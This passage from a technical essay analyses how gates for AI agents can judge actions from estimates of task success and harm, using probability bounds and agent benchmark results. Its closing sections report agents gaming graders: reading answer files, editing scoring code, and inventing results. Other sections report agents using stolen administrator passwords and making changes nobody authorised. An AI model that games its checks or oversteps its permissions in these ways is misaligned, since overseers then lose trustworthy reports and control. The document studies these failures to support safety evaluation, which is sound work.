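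The gate can change how the agent behaves. If the staff calibrate on an agent that ran without a gate, the data contain no second attempts after a denial. Those attempts may be safer than the first or just harder to recognize as harmful. Similarly, a limit calibrated on individual plans doesn't cover the plan the system picks for its high estimated success. The staff can restore the guarantee by calibrating on complete decisions, including retries and the choice of plan, but each decision then counts as only one example. They also need new labels whenever a change to the model, tools or gate alters what the agent proposes.

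## The case for assuming the worst about the unknown joint probability

A company may estimate P(S) from a test suite and P(H) from a separate audit, and have no past runs labeled for both success and harm. Multiplying the two estimates assumes independence, which can be badly wrong. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on pairs of agents that hand work to each other. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. A cautious designer can instead work out every joint probability that the two estimates allow and plan for the least favorable one.

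### What two marginals allow

None of the four outcomes can have a negative probability. If j is P(S and H), this gives four conditions:

- Harmful success: j ≥ 0
- Harmless success: P(S) − j ≥ 0, so j ≤ P(S)
- Harmful failure: P(H) − j ≥ 0, so j ≤ P(H)
- Harmless failure: 1 − P(S) − P(H) + j ≥ 0, so j ≥ P(S) + P(H) − 1

Together they give

max(0, P(S) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(S and H) ≤ min(P(S), P(H))

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, and both can be reached. If 100 runs are lined up with all the successes at the front, placing the harmful runs at the front too gives the largest possible overlap. Placing them at the back gives the smallest, because they then overlap with successes only if they outnumber the failures.

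For the billing job, P(S) is 0.8 and P(H) is 0.1, so the joint probability is between 0 and 0.1. Repairs A and B are at the two ends of this range, so any other repair with the same marginals falls between them. Its chance of harmless success is between 70% and 80%, and P(H given S) is between 0% and 12.5%. If the staff value a harmful success at −70, which makes the interaction term k equal to −30, the repair's expected utility is between 0 and 3.

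*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends the same bounds for pairs of safety controls unless someone has shown that the two controls are independent. If one control fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they could fail together up to 10% of the time, five times the 2% expected under independence.

### A gate with three verdicts

Suppose the staff set a threshold, such as a minimum score or a minimum chance of harmless success. The gate approves an action if the worst case meets the threshold and blocks it if even the best case falls short. Otherwise, the marginals aren't enough to decide, and the staff need joint data. They could run the repair repeatedly in a sandbox and record both success and harm each time. If the job can't wait, the gate can escalate the decision to a person.

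The gate approves both repairs if the staff require a 70% chance of harmless success and blocks both if they require 85%. At 75%, it needs joint data to decide. On the expected-utility scale, both repairs meet a threshold of 0 because the worst case is 0, but with a threshold of 1 the decision remains open.

The worst case can be the one with the fewest harmful successes. If the staff value a harmful success at −20, k is 20 and the score ranges from 3 to 5. An action now scores lowest when its harm occurs only in failures. Staff who can't agree on whether k is −30 or 20 have to allow for scores from 0 to 5.

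The same reasoning applies to risk models with many uncertain quantities. When nobody can defend a particular model of how the quantities depend on each other, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats the joint probabilities as unknowns and finds the extreme results across all joint probabilities consistent with the marginals.

### When the marginals are nearly enough

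The width of the interval equals the smallest of P(S), P(H), 1 − P(S) and 1 − P(H). If P(S) and P(H) add up to at most 1, the lower bound is 0 and the width is the smaller of the two. If they add up to more than 1, the width is 1 minus the larger of the two. The interval is therefore never wider than 0.5, and it is narrow whenever harm is rare.

If P(S) is 80% and P(H) is 1%, the chance of harmless success is between 79% and 80%. A company can establish such a low P(H) from harmless runs alone. According to *R-BED*, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) with confidence c. For 300 harmless runs and 95% confidence, this bound is about 1%.

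But a narrow interval can still fail to settle the decision, because the range of possible scores is the interval's width times the size of k. Suppose a harmful failure is worth −50, but a harmful success is worth −1,040 because the working job emails wrong invoices to every customer. Then k is −1,000. With harm at 1%, the score can range from −2.5 to 7.5, so the staff can't tell whether the repair is better than doing nothing.

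The interval is much wider when P(S) is 0.6 and P(H) is 0.4. The joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the chance of harmless success anything from 20% to 60%. But with the original values, where k is −30, the score is between −26 and −14, so the gate should block the action and the staff don't need to collect more data. The staff should therefore check whether the range of scores crosses the bar rather than how wide the interval is.

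Some published results leave intervals this wide. The success and safety rates that Li and colleagues reported for the robot model OpenVLA only narrow its rate of harmless success to between 8% and 50%, though their paper also reports that rate separately. The bounds don't apply to the computer-use agent SCOPE, because its two published marginals describe different sets of tasks.

### The fraction of people harmed by a treatment

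Medical researchers have a similar problem when they ask how many patients a treatment harms. A trial shows how many patients do well with the treatment and how many do well without it. But it can't show how many did badly with it and would have done well without it, since nobody can both receive and not receive the treatment. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which each version of a page gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The new version may have changed nothing, or it may have led half of the users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking.

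If p₀ is the chance of a good outcome without treatment and p₁ the chance with it, the Fréchet bounds give

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In the control group, 31% of patients died within 28 days, and the drug reduced this by 6 percentage points. These figures are consistent with a drug that saved 6% of patients and killed nobody, but also with one that saved 31% and killed 25% who would otherwise have lived.

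A doctor who follows the principle "do no harm" considers it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) shows that the expected value of a treatment then depends on the joint probability of the patient's outcomes with and without it, so no trial can determine that value exactly. The same problem arises for a gate with a nonzero k if only the marginals are known. But a company can usually record success and harm in the same run, so unlike medical researchers, it can remove this uncertainty.

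### Narrowing the interval

Even without joint data, the staff may be able to narrow the interval by dividing tasks into groups. Suppose half of the broken billing jobs have permission errors and the other half have bad settings.

| | Runs | Successes | Harmful runs | Possible harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission errors | 50 | 48 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Bad settings | 50 | 32 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
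| Total | 100 | 80 | 10 | 4 to 10 |

Only two runs in the first group failed, so at least four of its six harmful runs must have succeeded. The joint probability is now between 0.04 and 0.1, and the score is between 0 and 1.8. This works only if the staff calculate the bounds for each group before combining them, a point that *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes about treatment effects. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that two well-chosen groups are enough to reach either end of the tightest possible interval, though the two ends may need different groupings.

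Grouping rarely gives an exact answer. Kallus proves that patient characteristics determine the fraction harmed only if, among patients with the same characteristics, either the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is certain. Similarly, the staff could calculate the exact joint probability for repair B if they knew beforehand which jobs would lead the script to use a stolen password, because all of those repairs succeed and cause harm, and none of the others cause harm.

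Assuming that success and harm are independent within each group replaces the interval with a single number, but separate data on success and harm can't show whether that number is right. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) demonstrates the problem with survey data on credit-card debt and car loans. The separate shares allow anywhere from 0% to 40.6% of people to have the relevant combination of answers, while assuming independence within groups gives 21.2%.

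A weaker assumption is to specify only the sign of the association. If success and harm are positively associated or independent, the joint probability is between 0.08 and 0.1 and the score is between 0 and 0.6. If they are negatively associated or independent, the score is between 0.6 and 3. Experts may also be able to suggest a range for the correlation (phi), which Wu, Ding and colleagues use to tighten the bounds. But with the billing job's marginals, phi can't exceed 0.17, so an expert's assurance that it is below 0.3 doesn't tighten them.

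In medicine, a positive association is often plausible, because a healthier patient tends to do better with or without treatment. For Xigris, assuming one would lower the maximum share of patients killed by the drug from 25% to about 17%. For agents, there is no comparable general reason to expect one sign, and repairs A and B have opposite signs. A gate that assumed a negative association would give repair B a score of at least 0.6, although its true score is 0.

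### Using incomplete records

*Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) proves that records with only one of the two labels can also narrow the interval, even when no record contains both.

Suppose the staff know that 80 of 100 repairs succeeded and 10 caused harm, but they don't know which ones. For 80 of the repairs, a monitor recorded only whether the job ran, and it ran in 76. An incident team handled the other 20 and recorded only whether there was damage, which it found in nine. The other four successes must be among the incident team's repairs, so at most four of its nine harmful repairs succeeded. The tenth harmful repair was a monitored one and may also have succeeded. At most five repairs were therefore both successful and harmful, which lowers the upper bound on the joint probability from 0.1 to 0.05. The score is then at least 1.5,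 and the chance of harmless success is at least 75%.

The records help here because the staff chose selectively which label to record. If they had chosen at random, the monitored repairs would have included about 64 successes and 8 harmful runs, and the interval would still have been 0 to 0.1.

The effect can be large enough to reveal harm that can't be inferred from the marginals alone. In one of Tabri's examples, half of the population would end up below some threshold if everyone were treated, and half would if no one were. If being below the threshold is bad, the marginals allow the fraction harmed to be anything from 0% to 50%. But half of the people received the treatment, and 80% of both the treated and untreated groups ended up below the threshold. Since only half of the population would be below it without treatment, only 20% of the treated people would have been. The treatment therefore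 harmed at least 60% of them, or 30% of the population, even though its average effect across the population was zero.

This method requires the true totals, which may be hard to get when the records are selective. A random audit could establish how often harm occurs, but the auditors could usually record success too, which would give the staff the joint probability directly. Incomplete records are more useful when the totals already exist and nobody can go back to check the individual runs.

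### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Wu, Ding and colleagues object that the ends of the interval are realistic only in extreme situations, which here means that at least one of the four combinations of success and harm is impossible. This is a good objection when the marginals average over many kinds of action, because some harm will probably occur in successes and some in failures. It is weaker for a single action. In repair B, the login that causes the harm also makes the job run, so harmful failure is impossible.

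A less cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible loss from a mistake, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose for treatment decisions. In the example with scores from −2.5 to 7.5, wrongly approving the repair would lose at most 2.5, while wrongly blocking it would lose up to 7.5, so this rule would approve it. Another option is to average the best and worst cases, with a weight that reflects how optimistic the decision-makers are. Both are reasonable when the staff have to decide at once and can't collect joint data. But if ten sandbox runs are easy to do, approving the repair based on a midpoint is hard to defend.

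Worst-case bounds become too pessimistic when many events have to go right. Four stages that each work 75% of the time might never all work in the same run, so the lower bound on the chance of complete success is 0. If the stages were independent, the chance would be 32%. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence gives a more useful number, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a model can become more confident in a wrong answer as the data grow. They prefer to measure how often stages succeed together and calculate bounds from those frequencies. For one four-stage system, measuring fourteen frequencies instead of ten narrowed the interval between the bounds by 85.7% and raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%.

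### When the marginals are estimates

The bounds require exact values of P(S) and P(H), but the staff have only estimates. *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment* (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022) accounts for this by widening the interval by a margin of error at each end. For a randomized experiment, the margin depends only on the sample size and the chosen confidence level.

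Suppose the staff check 1,000 repairs for success and find 800, then check 1,000 others for harm and find 100. The exact 97.5% binomial confidence intervals are 77.0% to 82.8% for P(S) and 8.0% to 12.3% for P(H). We can be at least 95% confident that both intervals contain the true values. The worst case combines the lowest P(S) with the highest P(H) and assumes that all the harm occurs in successes. The best case does the opposite.

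| Data | Range of the score |
|---|---|
| Exact marginals | 0 to 3 |
| 10,000 runs checked for success, 10,000 others for harm | −0.6 to 3.4 |
| 1,000 runs checked for success, 1,000 others for harm | −2.2 to 4.3 |
| 1,000 runs of A checked for both | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 1,000 runs of B checked for both | −1.5 to 1.5 |

The last two rows are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the average score, assuming the outcomes occur in exactly the expected proportions. With 1,000 runs per label, more than half of the uncertainty comes from estimating the marginals, so a gate that ignored this part would be too confident. Larger samples reduce it, but the range can't become narrower than 0 to 3 as long as each run has only one label. If the bar is 1, a thousand runs with both labels are enough to approve repair A, but no number of separately labeled runs could show whether it meets the bar.

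## Do success and harm go together? What agent evaluations show

When every run is labeled for both success and harm, researchers can estimate their joint probability directly instead of bounding it. Several agent benchmarks publish enough counts to fill in all four combinations of success and harm, so readers can compare how often harm occurs in successful and failed runs. Harm is more common among successful runs in one large benchmark and among failed runs in three others.

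### Four benchmarks that label both events

*AgentS4D* tests agents on office tasks that contain a planted risk, such as a memo that falsely claims the authority of the HR department. The researchers ran each of 328 cases once with each of 20 combinations of model and scaffolding. They checked separately for the required document and for signs of harm they had defined in advance. For some kinds of harm, attempting a forbidden action was enough to count.

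*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks with no attacker. Harm here means a change the user did not authorize. In one task, a client complains by email about a software fault and the user asks the agent to respond. Four of the eleven models sent the reply but also commented on a linked internal ticket, which made their runs harmful successes.

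Li and colleagues report all four cells for each of 13 agents, and the table below shows the results for GPT-5 as the planner for a simulated household robot. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergencies in a simulated cockpit, such as an engine fire. A run succeeds if every required system and switch ends in the right state. It is harmful if the model breaks a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook, even if it later corrects the mistake.

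| | AgentS4D | SABench | BeSafe-Bench, GPT-5 | AeroCopilotBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless success | 1,794 | 1,720 | 40 | 1,024 |
| Harmful success | 4,344 | 252 | 66 | 20 |
| Harmless failure | 177 | 154 | 9 | 1,308 |
| Harmful failure | 117 | 85 | 46 | 276 |
| No safety verdict | 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm among successes | 70.6% | 12.8% | 62.3% | 1.9% |
| Harm among failures | 28.5% | 35.6% | 83.6% | 17.4% |

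The harm rates among failures and several of the counts are calculated from the published figures. GPT-5's counts are based on an assumed total of 161 runs, the number that fits its published percentages.

In *AgentS4D*, harm was about two and a half times as common in completed runs as in incomplete ones. Of the 411 incomplete runs, 117 had no safety verdict, but even if all 117 had been harmful, the rate among incomplete runs would be 57%, still below the 71% among completed runs. Some signs of harm are passages in the required document, so an agent that never writes the document can't produce them. That doesn't explain the whole gap either, because 818 harmful runs had no evidence of harm in the delivered work, and 810 of those runs completed the task.

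In the other three benchmarks, however, failed runs were more likely than successful ones to be harmful. They were nearly three times as likely in SABench and nine times as likely in the cockpit benchmark.

Success and harm can coincide often without being positively linked. Li and colleagues warn that strong task performance often coincides with severe violations, and GPT-5 both succeeded and did harm in 41% of its runs. But it succeeded in 66% of runs and did harm in 70%, so if the two were independent, they would have coincided in about 46% of runs, which is more often than they did.

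Even when successful runs are less likely to cause harm than failed ones, they can make up most of the harmful runs. In SABench, 252 of the 337 harmful runs met the goal, because successes outnumbered failures by eight to one.

GPT-5's result is typical of BeSafe-Bench, where the same calculation shows that harm was more common among failures than successes for 11 of the 13 agents. One of the 11 is OpenVLA, with harm in 43% of failures and 40% of successes when the corrected harmful-failure rate is used. RoboBrain2.0 had 64% in both groups. Only an old GPT-4 model on phone tasks had more harm among successes (28%) than failures (18%), but its percentages correspond to only 32 successes, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The phone rows are also slightly inconsistent, since this model's stated success rate is 25.58% but its two success cells add up to 26.67%.

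### When pooling reverses the sign

All of these comparisons mix different tasks, so they measure the pooled association, the link between success and harm when runs of different tasks or models are counted together. The within-task association, the link across repeated runs of one task by one agent, can have the opposite sign.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
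|---|---|---|---|
| P(S) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(H) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| P(S and H) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| P(H given S) | 5.6% | 60% | 19.2% |
| P(H given failure) | 0% | 31.4% | 27.5% |
| Covariance | 0.005 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

On easy tasks, harm occurs only in successes. On hard tasks, it is about twice as likely in a success as in a failure. Yet in the pooled data, harm is more common among failures, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because seven out of eight failures come from the hard tasks, where harm is common whether or not the agent succeeds.

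The law of total covariance shows where the reversal comes from:

pooled covariance = average covariance within tasks + covariance of the task averages

The average within tasks is (0.005 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.0325. The easy tasks have a success rate 0.3 above average and a harm rate 0.175 below average, and the hard tasks differ from average by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The second term is therefore −0.3 × 0.175 = −0.0525, and the two terms add up to −0.02.

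When a gate can identify a task as hard, it should use the joint probability for hard tasks, which is 0.18. If its designer had looked only at the pooled data and assumed a negative association, the gate would estimate that probability at no more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The pooled figure is right for a gate that can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, because it has to treat them alike. In general, a gate should use the association among the actions it can't distinguish.

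Such mixing occurs in SABench. In 45 of its tasks, the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask before it acts. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run counts as a success. The agent acted without asking in 192 of the 495 ambiguous runs, and those 192 account for most of the 252 harmful successes. Among the remaining tasks, only 4.1% of successes were harmful, while the rate among failures was still 36%.

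The covariance between success and harm splits the same way. Across all runs it is −0.022, the sum of −0.029 from the average covariance within the two groups and +0.007 from the difference between the groups. The rule for scoring ambiguous tasks therefore offsets about a quarter of the negative covariance within the groups.

Pooling the three settings in which Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 similarly narrows the gap in harm between failures and successes. Harm was more common among failures than among successes on the web (80% against 61%), on phones (33% against 28%) and in the household (84% against 62%). If the three settings count equally, the pooled rates are 61% for failures and 55% for successes, because the household runs had by far the highest success rate and a high rate of harm.

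### Do better agents do more harm?

Evaluations can instead compare overall rates across agents to see whether those that complete more tasks also cause more harm. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but concluded that designers could improve both at once.

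Results from the newer benchmarks also conflict on whether success and harm go together. The figures below are calculated from the published rates. For the cockpit, completion is the average share of goals a model achieved.

| | Agents | Correlation of completion and harm rates | Share of the pooled covariance due to differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentS4D | 20 | 0.36 | 6% |
| SABench | 11 | 0.08 | about 0% |
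| AeroCopilotBench | 12 | −0.90 | about a third |

A correlation of 0.36 across 20 agents could be due to chance, particularly since the agents use only five models between them. In the cockpit evaluation, the relation is strong. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 94% of its goals and broke a safety rule in 3% of runs, while the smallest Qwen model achieved 49% and broke a rule in 20% of runs. Knowledge of the emergency procedure presumably helps a model both achieve its goals and follow the safety rules.

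The last column, which applies the law of total covariance with agents in place of tasks, matters more for the sign of the pooled results. Differences between agents account for very little of the positive link in *AgentS4D* or the negative link in SABench, so both links arise within agents. In SABench, each of the 11 models had a higher harm rate in its failures than in its successes, although the difference was less than two percentage points for the two safest models.

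Changing an agent's instructions can produce the opposite sign on the very same tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports a test on 115 SABench tasks in which the researchers told three models to stop and ask before any external change or any change to something the user hadn't named. For GPT-5.4, the harm rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and the success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. All of the lost successes came from the 70 tasks that an agent can fail, where success dropped by about 27 percentage points. The other two models changed in the same direction. So if a developer plots versions of one agent with more and less cautious instructions, success and harm will rise together, even though harm is more common in each version's failures. (At least, it was in the main test. The paper doesn't split these runs into four cells.)

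### Comparing tasks

SABench includes some tasks designed so that harm would come on top of the requested work. In the overreach tasks, the agent can easily do something extra, like the comment on the internal ticket. In the cascade tasks, the requested change can set off others, such as unwanted invitations to outside partners. One would expect success and harm to be positively linked in these tasks, since the likely mistake is to do the job and then more.

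The published totals rule that out for the two families combined. They had 101 harmful runs, but all the non-ambiguous tasks had only 60 harmful successes, so at least 41 of the 101 runs failed. Even if every failure in the benchmark had occurred in these two families, at least 17% of their failures would have been harmful, compared with at most 7% of their successes.

Any comparison of harm in successful and failed runs depends on how many of the failures were cautious stops and how many were botched attempts. On non-ambiguous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 29 times. In 27 of those failures (17.3% of its runs on these tasks), it asked an unnecessary question and changed nothing, so it missed the goal. The other two were harmful. Gemini 3 Flash failed only nine times, four times by asking and five times by doing harm. The harm rate among failures was therefore 7% for Pro and 56% for Flash,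 mostly because Pro more often failed by stopping.

A cleaner comparison holds the task fixed and changes only whether the agent is allowed to do it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) does this with 188 pairs of company tasks. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse in the suspicious version, where the notice is already in force, and approve in the legitimate version, where it takes effect later. Zhao and Lin ran 12 models three times on each version.

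| Twin task | Harm in the suspicious version | No harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 747 | 5,213 | 12.5% |
| Not completed | 55 | 579 | 8.7% |

The harm rates are calculated from the published pair counts. The link is positive but weak, and it is less certain than 6,594 pairs of runs would normally make it, because they come from only 71 original tasks. The link fits the idea that an agent more willing to act will finish more permitted work and also do more that it shouldn't.

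This is only a partial control, because the harm and the completion come from different runs. Each run starts from a fresh state, so an accident in one can't affect the other. If the runs are independent once the model and the task pair are fixed, any association between harm and completion must come from stable differences between models and between task pairs. The second term in the law of total covariance measures this association. Zhao and Lin's pairs don't measure the first term, which is the association across repeated runs of one task.

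They also show how a benchmark's mix of tasks can determine the sign of the link between success (S) and harm (H). In a suspicious task like the payment, doing what the user asked is the harm, so if S means the payment went through, S and H always occur together. In the legitimate version of the task, the same payment is a harmless success. A benchmark with many prohibited requests will therefore tend toward a positive link, while one with only permitted requests can have a link of either sign.

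Harm can also be concentrated in very few tasks. In a follow-up study on 27 tasks, Zhao and Lin removed the records that would settle whether the agent had permission. Agents went ahead in 100 of 972 runs, and 61 of these were on four privacy tasks. In one of them, which required a complete count of earlier data exports, they went ahead 72% of the time. The pooled link between success and harm would be positive if these four tasks happened to be easy to complete and negative if they were hard. Either way, it would be weak evidence about the other 23 tasks.

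The cockpit benchmark has a similar group of ten tasks, each with an electrical fire. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on any of them. These tasks also have rules that are easy to break, such as not restoring power until the fire is out. In one run, a model left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. It then opened the vents and restored power, which broke two kinds of rule. In that run, one omission led to both the failure and the harm. But tasks like these would make the pooled link between success and harm more negative even if the two were unrelated within each task.

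### Comparing repeated runs

Measuring how success and harm are associated within a task requires repeated runs of that task by the same agent. *AgentS4D* and SABench have only one run for each task and agent. SABench's published traces allow a comparison of the 11 models on each task, but that comparison also reflects differences between the models. DeputyBench repeats every task three times, but it measures completion only in the legitimate twins and counts a twin as completed only if the agent did no harm there.

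AeroCopilotBench has what is needed, with three runs for each of 876 combinations of model and task and separate checks for completion and safety. Yuan and colleagues report that 268 of these combinations had both full successes and failures, where a full success also had to be safe. They don't report the four cells for each combination, but the calculation would be simple. For a group of n runs, the covariance has the same sign as

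(harmful successes × harmless failures) − (harmless successes × harmful failures)

and dividing this by n × (n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate. A group with one harmful success and two harmless failures scores 2/6, or about 0.33. A group with two harmless successes and one harmful failure scores −0.33. A group in which all three runs fail scores 0, however many were harmful. The average over all 876 groups estimates the within-task covariance.

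The totals rule out a strong positive link on average between success and harm in repeated cockpit runs. A group can score above 0 only if it contains a harmful success, and there were 20 of those, so at most 20 groups can have a positive score. Even if all 20 scored 0.33, the average would be below 0.008. The link could still be weakly positive, negative or absent.

Some evidence suggests that chance differences between runs matter in this benchmark. Of the required steps that a model omitted in failed runs, it completed between 44% and 89% in another run of the same task, depending on the model. Many failures are therefore not simply due to missing knowledge, and a within-task comparison would have variation between runs to analyze.

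### What the patterns mean for a gate

The table compares the actual rate of harmful success with the rate expected if success and harm were independent, and with the range possible given their separate rates. Runs without a safety verdict are counted as harmless, and most of the figures are derived by arithmetic.

| | Harmful success | If independent | Possible range | Share of harmful runs that failed |
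|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentS4D | 66.2% | 63.7% | 61.7% to 68.0% | 3% |
| SABench | 11.4% | 13.6% | 4.4% to 15.2% | 25% |
| BeSafe-Bench, GPT-5 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 35.4% to 65.8% | 41% |
| AeroCopilotBench | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0% to 11.3% | 93% |

The cockpit pattern suits the dual-threshold rule best. A gate that predicted failure perfectly and blocked every run that was going to fail would prevent 93% of the harmful runs without estimating harm, so the minimum for P(S) would provide much of the protection that a harm limit would. In *AgentS4D*, the same gate would prevent only 3% of the harmful runs, and nearly all the protection would have to come from the harm limit.

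The results in *AgentS4D* are the strongest argument for counting only harmless successes. Agents completed the task in 94% of runs, but only 27% of runs were both completed and judged safe, so a company that looked only at completion would badly misjudge the agents. In the cockpit, the two rates were 39.7% and 39.0%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

These evaluations give less support for weighing all four outcomes than its advocates might expect. With the values from the billing job that make k equal to −30, assuming independence would put the average score off by only about 0.7 in *AgentS4D* and 1.1 in the cockpit, on a scale where a harmless success is worth 10. The error could be much larger for a single action, as it was for repairs A and B, because positive and negative links between success and harm can cancel out in an average over many tasks.

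The sign of the correlation between success and harm affects statistical guarantees only by determining which limits a gate can meet. In *AgentS4D*, if a gate may approve harm in at most 2% of runs, even a perfect gate could approve successes in only about 29% of runs.

The true joint probabilities fall at very different points within the ranges that the marginals allow. In *AgentS4D*, the joint probability is about 70% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one, and in the cockpit it is 7% of the way, so no single rule of thumb would have predicted both. For a designer who has only the marginals, this supports planning for the whole range until someone has measured the joint probability for the kind of task at hand, and it counts against assuming a positive link by default.

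None of these benchmarks measures whether success and harm go together across alternative plans for the same task, so they don't show whether an agent that picks the plan with the highest P(S) tends to pick harmful ones.

### What would settle the sign

The most useful experiment would run the same agent many times on the same tasks, including some it sometimes fails, and label every run for both success and harm. Suppose harm occurs in 70% of successes and 50% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 180 runs of one task give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 94% success rate, as in *AgentS4D*, the same chance requires about 860 runs because failures are rare.

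The researchers should also record whether the agent encountered the risk. In *AgentS4D*, 543 of the 1,971 safe runs have no confirmed contact with the planted content, usually because the agent never opened the file or page that held it. If such runs are more often incomplete, some of the positive link between success and harm reflects how far the agent got rather than how it responded to the risk. Comparing success and harm only among runs with confirmed contact would remove most of this problem. The researchers should also label each failure by whether the agent stopped to ask or tried the task and got it wrong.

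The labels also need checking. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of changes from SABench, including 58 that the benchmark had flagged as unauthorized, and a majority judged 6 of those 58 acceptable. Such errors matter little if they are equally common in successful and failed runs. But if reviewers look harder at failed runs, or notice harm there sooner, they can create a spurious negative link between success and harm.

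Even in good data, the relationship between success and harm may vary by task. Harm could be more common among successes on tasks where an agent is likely to do too much, and among failures on tasks where it can pick the wrong target. Researchers should therefore publish all four cells of the success-by-harm table for each task and agent, so that a gate's designers can use the results from tasks that resemble their own.

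## Why success and harm occur together

Counts of successful and harmful runs show whether success and harm occur together, but not why. Suppose the staff have a third repair for the billing job, action C. Like repair B, it has 70 harmless successes, 20 harmless failures, and 10 cases in which it logs in with an administrator's password and the job runs. But C's script looks for the password before trying its own permissions, which would have been enough in those 10 cases.

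If the staff delete the password from the settings file, neither script can break in. B's success rate then falls from 80% to 70%, while C's stays at 80%. No one could have predicted this difference from the four outcome cells alone, because they are identical for B and C.

The missing number is the share of harmful successes that would still succeed without the harm. If r is that share, removing the harmful route costs at most

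lost success = (1 − r) × P(S and H)

This loss is 0.1 for B, where r is 0, and 0 for C, where r is 1. It can be smaller if some harmful failures turn into successes. Records of what an agent did don't show r, so measuring it requires changing the conditions and running the task again.

The difference matters for a gate that requires at least 75% success and at most 2% harm, because repair B cannot meet both limits, but C can once the password is gone.

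| Cause | Path | Sign it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as the means | harm → success | positive | block the harmful step |
| Broad access | access → success and harm | positive across permission settings | change the permissions, keep the task |
| Capability or persistence | getting far → success and harm | positive across agents and step limits | change the step limit, add a harmless version |
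| Incompetence | mistake → failure and damage | negative | correct the mistake |
| Selection | success and harm → which runs remain | either | label a random sample of all runs |

### Shortcuts the agent didn't need

Harm is a means to success when the harmful step itself moves the task forward. In privilege escalation, the agent gains permissions nobody gave it, as in repair B. In specification gaming, it meets the literal goal without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when the goal is a score.

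In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested whether agents needed such shortcuts. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Possible shortcuts included reading a file with the answers, editing the scoring code and inventing an intermediate result. Thaman then removed many of these shortcuts by restricting file access, randomizing intermediate outputs, protecting the grader and checking each step.

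Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. If every exploit that disappeared had been necessary for its run to succeed, success would have fallen by 5.7 points. The published confidence interval for the drop in exploits implies about 3,300 runs in each environment. If those runs are independent, the true drop in success is probably no more than about 2 points, so most of the exploits were not needed.

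In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, a task that takes about eight tool calls. It instead found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls, and the grader marked the run correct. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly, just as repair C would.

Some of the other exploits may never have produced a success. The grader recomputed the results on hidden data, so an agent that fooled only the visible checks would usually fail. One DeepSeek model, for example, invented performance figures and saved an empty file in place of a trained model. Thaman doesn't report how many exploits ended in success, so we can't tell which shortcuts the agents could replace and which simply didn't work, but removing either kind lowers the success rate only slightly.

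Whether a shortcut works can also depend on which test measures success. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, every row of data belongs to a user or device with its own hidden offset. An agent can estimate the offset by averaging the training values for that user or device. This improves the score on the public test, because that test has the same users or devices, but fails on a hidden test with new ones.

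The link between success and harm is positive if success means a high public score, because the shortcut raises that score, but it is probably negative if success means a model that works on new users. The honest method can't match the shortcut's public score, so whether an agent needs the shortcut depends on the score the staff demand.

Two language models judged every run, and 57.1% of their judgments found reward hacking. In half of the runs, the prompt warned the agents against invalid methods such as exploiting overlap between the training and test data. The warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. The other six agents averaged a drop of about 3 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose slightly.

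A warning leaves the shortcut in place, so it tests whether an agent is willing to cheat, not whether it needs to. That may be why the warning had much less effect than hardening did in Thaman's experiment, though the tasks and models also differ.

### Violations the agent did need

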